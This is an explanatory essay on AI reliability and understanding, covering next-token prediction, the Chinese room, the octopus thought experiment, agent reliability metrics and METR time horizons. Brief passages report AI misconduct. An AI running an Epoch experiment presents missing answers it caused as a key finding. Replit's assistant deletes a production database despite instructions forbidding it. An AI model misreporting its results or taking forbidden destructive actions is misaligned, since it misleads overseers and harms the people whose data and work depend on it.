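# Reliability Without Understanding in AI Systems, and What the Errors of Language Models Reveal

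## Language models, their errors and the two inferences in dispute

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to be useful. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These systems now solve open problems in mathematics, but they also make basic mistakes that a competent office worker would avoid. Philosophers, computer scientists and the companies that sell the models disagree about why they do both. Some hold that the mistakes occur because a language model does not understand what it produces, and that such a system can never be reliable, meaning dependable over a stated range of tasks and conditions. Others hold that reliability comes from training, testing and the software around the model, regardless of whether the model understands anything.

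Two results from 2026 show how wide the gap between success and failure can be. The success concerns a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for decades most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had built his grid from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form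 a + bi with a and b whole. The proof replaces them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to bear on the question. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that the news "shook the mathematical world". According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies.

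Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six models some of the work its own staff do. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard the group sets for its employees, even though the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of capabilities. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round with slightly older models, which shows more clearly what went wrong. The two best models in that round satisfied 65% of the items on the graders' list, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those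 models could do. However, Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets it acceptably right on the first try most of the time.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. "Apple" may be a single token and "unbelievable" three (un, believ, able), according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the log loss, which at each position in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. To produce text,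 a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

Murray Shanahan (2022) pointed out in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who gives a model a factual prompt such as "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is in effect asking which words are likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good continuation, as is "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed, or "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". The first is true of the world, the second is true only in a novel and the third is hardly a claim at all, but the prediction task is the same each time.

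A network with only this training is not yet a chatbot. Developers once made it converse by placing a hidden script before the user's question, in which a knowledgeable assistant answers correctly, so that a correct answer became the likely continuation. They now rely mainly on post-training, a further stage in which they reward or correct the model's answers. Much of this can be automated in programming and mathematics, because software can check whether code runs or a proof is correct. Shanahan held that his description still applies after such training, and formally it does, since the network still outputs probabilities for the next token. But those probabilities now reflect which answers earned rewards as well as what a human author would have written next.

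Post-training also produced the reasoning model, a language model that writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, before the final answer. The idea goes back to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if a user showed them worked examples or told them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1 made this step-by-step writing automatic in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can serve as scratch paper whether or not it matches how the model arrives at its answer.

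The last ingredient is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its tasks, and repeats or checks its work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that can check a formal proof line by line. When Quanta Magazine asked whether something similar had been used for the unit distance proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pointed to the chain of thought and said that humans do not use Lean when they reason. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, so outsiders have limited evidence of how the model found the proof.

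The training objective scores a language model's outputs and leaves open how the network computes them, so it does not show that the model merely tracks which words tend to follow which. Similarly, a teacher who marks only the answers to a page of sums cannot tell from the marks which pupils carry digits properly and which have memorised the page. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even simple linear next-token predictors can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if their training data include chains of thought. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some functions need many intermediate tokens. The theorem concerns what such a predictor can learn, not what any particular commercial model has learned.

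*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a test could distinguish a model's output from real text by looking at k tokens at a time, one could use that test to lower the model's next-token loss. A model with a low enough loss must therefore produce longer passages that pass such tests, even though its training only scored one token at a time. The result is stronger for imitation than for truth, because the text that the model learns to imitate contains human mistakes.

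Sceptics accept that next-token training allows a model to learn good methods, but doubt that it favours them. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that this training treats an explanation of how to multiply and the problem 23 × 17 as two unrelated pieces of text to complete, with nothing to connect the procedure to its execution. A model could then describe long multiplication perfectly and still get the product wrong. That is a real possibility for a network with no other training, though rewarding correct products presumably provides some of the missing connection. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes the milder claim that next-word prediction leaves traces in a model's errors, much as the human appetite for sugar and fat, which was useful when such food was scarce, causes trouble where it is plentiful.

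None of this justifies calling a language model "just a next-token predictor". Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, say the phrase underrates the models, and they name Shanahan as having stated the popular view explicitly. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he had never meant it that way. He had been advising on when to use words such as "belief", and he wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

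### The two inferences

Arguments about understanding and error run in two directions. The inference from process to performance starts with what a model lacks and ends with how it will behave:

1. Language models do not understand or evaluate what they produce.
2. A system that does not understand or evaluate what it produces cannot be reliable.
3. Therefore language models are not reliable.

The inference from performance to process starts with the mistakes:

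1. Language models make errors of a certain kind.
2. A system that understood would not make errors of that kind.
3. Therefore language models do not understand.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise, and critics of the same argument often reject different ones. Bubeck denies that models lack understanding in the relevant sense. He says OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, instead works from the hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. But he grants that they produce impressive results and credits part of their success to ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. He therefore rejects the premise that a system without understanding cannot be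 reliable, at least when something else checks its output.

That premise is also ambiguous about what the system is. Shanahan distinguishes the bare network, which maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities and does nothing until someone embeds it in a program, from the chatbot or robot built around it. People call all of these language models. The bare network may never evaluate a statement, but a larger system that includes a proof checker does evaluate proofs. Showing that the network never evaluates statements is therefore not enough to show that the finished product is unreliable.

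Some critics of the inference from errors deny that the errors persist. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles past a certain difficulty, and Bubeck attributes the result to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of the newest models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact). Other critics accept that the errors occur but deny that understanding would have prevented them, since people who understand arithmetic still add up columns wrongly when they are tired. So the argument depends heavily on the phrase "of a certain kind", and the kind is hard to specify. The experiment with the 22% of missing answers illustrates the difficulty. Anyone who grasps what a text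 limit does ought to suspect the limit before drawing conclusions about the models, but a hurried junior researcher might fail to do so, and nobody would conclude that the researcher understood nothing about experiments.

People infer how a model works from its successes as well as its errors. OpenAI, for example, presents the unit distance proof as a demonstration of "the depth of reasoning these systems now support". One proof also does not show that a model is reliable, even at proofs. Judging reliability requires knowing how often the model succeeds across many problems and attempts.

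Sceptics often combine the two inferences. They argue that a model does not understand because it fails on some puzzle, and that it is unreliable because it does not understand. They use the claim about understanding to predict failures on tasks nobody has tried. The claim would add nothing to the observed failure if the conclusion covered only the puzzle. The dispute matters in practice because a hospital or bank choosing a model wants to know how it will perform on future cases.

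### Parrots and submarines

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early statement of the sceptical position. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning", and calls it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The paper gives two arguments for this view. The first is based on errors. Models performed worse when researchers removed accidental cues to the right answer from tests on which the models had excelled, and the paper took this to show that no understanding was taking place. The second argument does not depend on errors. It holds that a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only the forms, so a model has no access to meaning however well it scores.

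The models in question were BERT and GPT-3. Altered tests can show that a particular system relied on accidental cues, but that result alone does not show that systems with different training do the same. The argument from form, if sound, would apply to those systems too, because it concerns text as such. It also has less bearing on reliability than readers often suppose. The paper mainly warned that people would mistake fluent text for the considered statement of someone accountable for it, and would absorb the prejudices of the training data.

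Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, argues in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* that language models are unreliable because they mine text for statistical patterns without knowing how words relate to the real world, and so cannot tell true statements from false ones. The argument extends his older criticism of data mining, in which a computer searches large data sets for correlations. He holds that more data produces many more coincidences while the number of useful relationships stays limited, so a pattern found this way is probably worthless. His examples of failures include an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed customers about bereavement fares and lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases that did not exist. These examples show that failures happen, but not how often.

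In one of Smith's examples, though, new data exposed a faulty trading rule without anyone having to decide whether the algorithm understood the stock market. Researchers found a rule based on Google searches for the word "debt" that returned 23.0% a year over seven years, against 2.2% for holding the shares. In the following seven years, the rule returned 2.81% and holding returned 8.60%. A pattern that kept working would have passed the same test. Smith answers that expert trainers cannot anticipate every prompt. Testers can't either, and for conditions that no test has covered, it is fair to ask what, other than understanding, would give grounds for confidence.

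The usual reply to this line of thought predates these systems. In 1984 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the sea whatever one calls its motion, and a buyer cares about how deep and far it can go and whether it leaks. Bubeck similarly says it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, adds a stricter requirement, that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

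Dijkstra's comparison settles a dispute over words, but it leaves open the question of how the machine works, which engineers have to answer to say at what depth a submarine's hull will fail. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that opaque methods can be useful, and cites AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structures of proteins. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that would let people trust a system in fields where they can't verify its answers. Mathematicians could check the unit distance proof line by line without knowing how the model had found it, but a traveller who asks an airline's chatbot about a bereavement fare is much less able to check the answer.

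## What it means for a system to be reliable

Someone who can't check an answer needs to know how often answers of that kind are right, and under what conditions. The standard engineering definition of reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a given length of time under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and fixed conditions. Agents, which are language models with scaffolding that lets them act on websites, files and databases, meet none of these assumptions. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule along the way, users can ask it for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing.

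A claim of reliability therefore needs an operating range, the set of tasks and conditions that the claim covers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, shows that the agents' success varies widely by task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model once it is trained). A manager could not use a single percentage to decide whether to rely on them.

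Sceptics who assume that a system without understanding cannot be reliable also have to specify the range of tasks they mean. Their premise could be true of an agent that must handle any request but false of one that only monitors training runs. The engineers' definition does not cover how a system reaches its answers, so reliability can be measured without first settling whether the system understands anything.

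### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose that two agents each score 80% on a set of ten tasks. A steady agent always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. An erratic agent solves every task 80% of the time, at random. Rabanser and colleagues separate such cases with a measure called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent solves a given task, and the sum runs over all tasks. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. Each of the erratic agent's tasks contributes 0.6², or 0.36.

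| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of solving a random task five times running | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Chance of solving it at least once in five tries | 0.8 | 0.9997 |

The steady agent's owner can find the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else. The erratic agent could fail on any task, which is bad for an airline that has to treat customers with the same claim alike. But the erratic agent does better on the last row, so a mathematician would prefer it if a proof checker can pick out the one good attempt. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1.

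Even a low failure rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and every step must succeed, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 90% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and never repaired. Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents, which can retry a failed step or have their work checked. An agent that caught and repaired nine in ten of its errors would finish about 90% of the time.

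One error can also lead to others, which makes the calculation too optimistic. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 kept repeating invented facts after users corrected it and, in long conversations, produced hostile messages or declarations of love. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, have long treated reliability as more than an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed these industries' standards and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve measures of reliability for AI agents.

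Consistency covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses, as well as its outcomes. An agent might use 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on the same request the next, which makes budgeting difficult even if both answers are right.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when users word them differently, it scores 0.75. The study applies this ratio to paraphrased instructions, tool failures and harmless changes in format, such as a database that starts returning dates in a new style.

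Predictability concerns whether users can tell in advance, or at least before acting on an answer, that the agent has probably failed. It has two main parts. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, the researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

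calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|

In this formula, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. Measuring calibration shows whether an agent is systematically overconfident or underconfident. If a code reviewer is right about only 55% of the bugs it reports with 90% confidence, a team that automatically blocks changes at that confidence level will block a lot of good code.

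Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidence scores would get about 0.5.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If the steady agent states 80% confidence on all ten tasks, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't indicate which two it will fail. If it states 60% on the eight it solves and 50% on the two it fails, its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is only 0.58. The badly calibrated version is more useful to a bank that wants to send doubtful cases to its staff, because the bank only needs to rank cases by confidence.

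The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, computed as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. The score rewards both qualities, but it also rises with accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. For example, an agent that states its true average success rate as its confidence on every task can't tell its successes from its failures, but it scores 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time.

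Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm follows. For example, Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score can partly obscure them too, since an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%, though few companies would consider the two interchangeable.

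### What tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark they used, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the remaining 26.

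Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in its working environment. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, even though accuracy had risen considerably. The difference may be because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and leave fewer ways to go wrong.

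Outcome consistency remained low in every model. Agents often failed a task they had solved on another run, even though the researchers had turned off random token sampling wherever the settings allowed it. Small rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can still change what an agent does. The agents picked similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The formula may also explain the result, because a weak model that fails the hard tasks every time receives the maximum consistency score on them.

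In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when tools failed or formats changed. Surprisingly, many did worse when someone only reworded the instructions, and the size of that effect differed a lot between models. An agent could recover from a server error but still book the wrong flight because a customer wrote "Friday AM", which would make it dependable only in a limited sense.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Users therefore have more reason to trust these models' average confidence, but confidence in individual answers is not always a better guide to which ones to check. The most capable models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

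Faulty tests accounted for some of the apparent unreliability. Predictability scores were lower on the full τ-bench, which includes the 24 faulty tasks, than on the cleaned version. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, so those tasks don't explain the weakness on these two measures.

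Two benchmarks are too few to support firm conclusions about agents in general, and 26 tasks is a small number. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark and did not test the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Users cannot turn off the randomness in reasoning models, so the study ran them at their providers' default settings, which may have lowered their consistency relative to other models. The study also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Epoch later tried on its own work.

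Running each task only five times, however, tends to make an erratic agent look steadier than it is, because it will sometimes succeed five times by luck. The erratic agent in the table has a true consistency of 0.36, but its measured consistency over five runs per task would average 0.49. The low consistency in the study is therefore unlikely to result from too few runs.

Measuring consistency and calibration separately may matter less as models become more accurate. An agent that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. At an average accuracy of 80%, outcome consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it gives a buyer useful information. At 99%,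 it cannot fall below 0.96, so measuring it separately adds little. However, even a perfect benchmark score does not show how a model will perform when the wording changes.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on who checks its output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads its code, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended.

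### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses human working time to measure the gap between what a model can do and what it does dependably. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) formally defines an agent's q-time horizon as the value of t at which p(t) = q, where p(t) is the probability that the agent solves a task that takes a person time t. The agent therefore succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and four times in five on tasks at its 80% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that neither horizon is the time an agent can work on its own, because agents are usually several times faster than people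 on tasks they complete.

The two horizons differ greatly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (reported on the LessWrong forum by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold in half a year, while the 80% horizon grew two and a half times.

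If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the calculation with 100 steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this gap. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least about 0.67, closer to the steady agent than the erratic one. Much of its unreliability came from particular tasks that a user could learn to avoid.

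The newest figures are very uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That month Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contain too few tasks that are hard for such a model. Even after an expansion in January, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

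The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Metavert recommends the 80% horizon as the better guide to how much work one can hand over without review. That seems right, but it is a weak guide to which agent is the more dependable. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, which has the form

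log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one β for all 26 agents predicted held-out results better, on nearly every measure, than giving each agent its own. With a shared β, the 50% horizon is the same multiple of the 80% horizon for every agent, so the 80% figure adds nothing about any particular one. The apparent widening of the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 may owe something to separately fitted curves.

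They also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. So extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An 80% success rate is still far below what many jobs require. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. METR does not publish even a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability but has not measured it.

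METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and software can score the results. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's results with Epoch's index of capabilities gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which makes those estimates about 12 and 9 minutes.

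The 26.7 hours is extrapolated well beyond what METR considers measurable, which makes the ratios less secure. Some real tasks may also be impossible as set, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon at all. But the company's data show a wide gap without any extrapolation. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

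## What it means for a system to understand

Engineers can count an agent's failures without agreeing about its mind. Understanding has no comparable measure, and people who deny that language models understand mean different things by the word. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that the models produce plausible explanations without grounding them in "truth, semantics, verification, or understanding", and that people must therefore examine the output critically. A system that never verifies its answers will let through mistakes that a check would catch, although other software can do the checking. Floridi and colleagues accept this, but think the need for such software proves their point. Whether a lack of understanding would also cause errors depends on what understanding is.

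### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives badly burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that fact. Some researchers held that such a machine literally understood the story.

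In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies the symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in a story and questions about it, and they treat what he sends back as answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either. He argues that the symbol manipulation lacks intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. He knows that the English word "hamburger"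 refers to hamburgers, but he knows only the rules for arranging the Chinese symbols, not what they refer to.

According to the systems reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders of the reply respond that two systems would then share one head, and that the Chinese one understands even though the English speaker doesn't. Searle objects that the only evidence for this second system is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. That objection seems fair, but his memorisation argument has a gap too. It assumes that if the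 man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does, yet people are unaware of much that their own brains do.

Whether this argument succeeds makes no difference to reliability. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it makes only the mistakes a native speaker would make. He also holds that a computer understands nothing at all, just like an adding machine, and adding machines are better at sums than most people. Believing that language models lack understanding in this sense is therefore no reason to expect errors from them. Nor can their errors show that they lack it, because Searle would say the same of a model that made none.

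A sceptic may reasonably doubt that anyone could ever write such good rules, but that is a doubt about what programs can do. Searle's argument doesn't support it, since he means the argument to hold for any program.

Understanding as a conscious experience, the feeling that something makes sense, explains errors no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. Feeling confused is more useful because it makes people stop and check, but a system could get much the same benefit from a confidence score that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

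### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender, later one of the authors of the stochastic parrots paper, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University proposed a kind of understanding whose absence does lead to errors. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand is to recover i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. A system that learns only from text sees many examples of e and none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has too little to learn the pairs from.

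They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A. She has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus has no useful reply. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

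Searle granted that a system without understanding could answer like a native speaker. Bender and Koller disagree, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because people keep talking about new situations. Their account predicts that such a system should handle routine conversation well but make errors when giving practical advice about unfamiliar objects.

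The main reply to the octopus argument is that text reflects much of the world's structure. The octopus only has to send back words. To give good advice, it needs to know that people can sharpen sticks and tie them together and that a bear can outrun a person. People have written all of this down, though perhaps not in the messages of two islanders. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points to evidence that models do pick up such structure. Researchers have found internal features for latitude and longitude in the language model Llama 2, and a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to track the board.

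Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that the octopus in their thought experiment could succeed if it saw more text. They answer that since people always have new things to say, the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But this follows only if the octopus has to store its replies one by one, and a learner that works out general rules can deal with messages it has never seen.

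Their argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies to systems trained solely to predict text, and they exempt systems that learn from anything more. They even concede that a large collection of computer programs contains tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner could conceivably use these to discover what the code does if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Post-training that rewards a model when its code runs correctly supplies this kind of information directly.

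Lack of contact with the world still causes some errors. A chatbot without live data has no way to determine whether this morning's flight has left. Neither does a pilot in a windowless room, but nobody would say the pilot doesn't understand flights. Both lack a fact that a departure board or a software tool can provide.

### Grasping how things connect

Philosophers who study understanding for its own sake usually mean something closer to Jonathan Kvanvig's account. He holds that to understand a subject is to grasp the "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" about it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

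In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) explains what grasping adds to knowing. A woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills. A friend who wasn't there can learn from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill. He knows the cause, but he might be unable to say whether the coffee would also have spilled with a harder knock, or with no knock at all. Someone who understands why it spilled can answer such questions. In Grimm's account, grasping a system means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would or would not change another.

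Structural understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect. People show this ability by using the connections in new cases. Alison Hills calls a similar ability "cognitive control". A person may accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Someone who understands that relationship can use it to draw further inferences. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen before.

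Some philosophers do not think the ability to respond to changing conditions is special to understanding. Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires it, since a person who knows this would also have got the colour right had the light been green. However the ability is classified, lacking it would cause errors. A mechanic who had only memorised a list of faults and repairs would do well on the listed faults and badly on the rest. Structural understanding therefore matters most at the edge of a system's operating range, where cases are unfamiliar.

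Having a connected picture doesn't guarantee right answers. In a variation on the coffee shop story, Grimm imagines a shaman who believes, on misleading evidence, that he made the cup spill by willing it. The shaman can say what would have happened if he had not willed it, and his story fits everything else he believes, but the structure he grasps is false. So a consistent set of wrong answers may come from a mistaken picture of how things connect or from having no picture at all.

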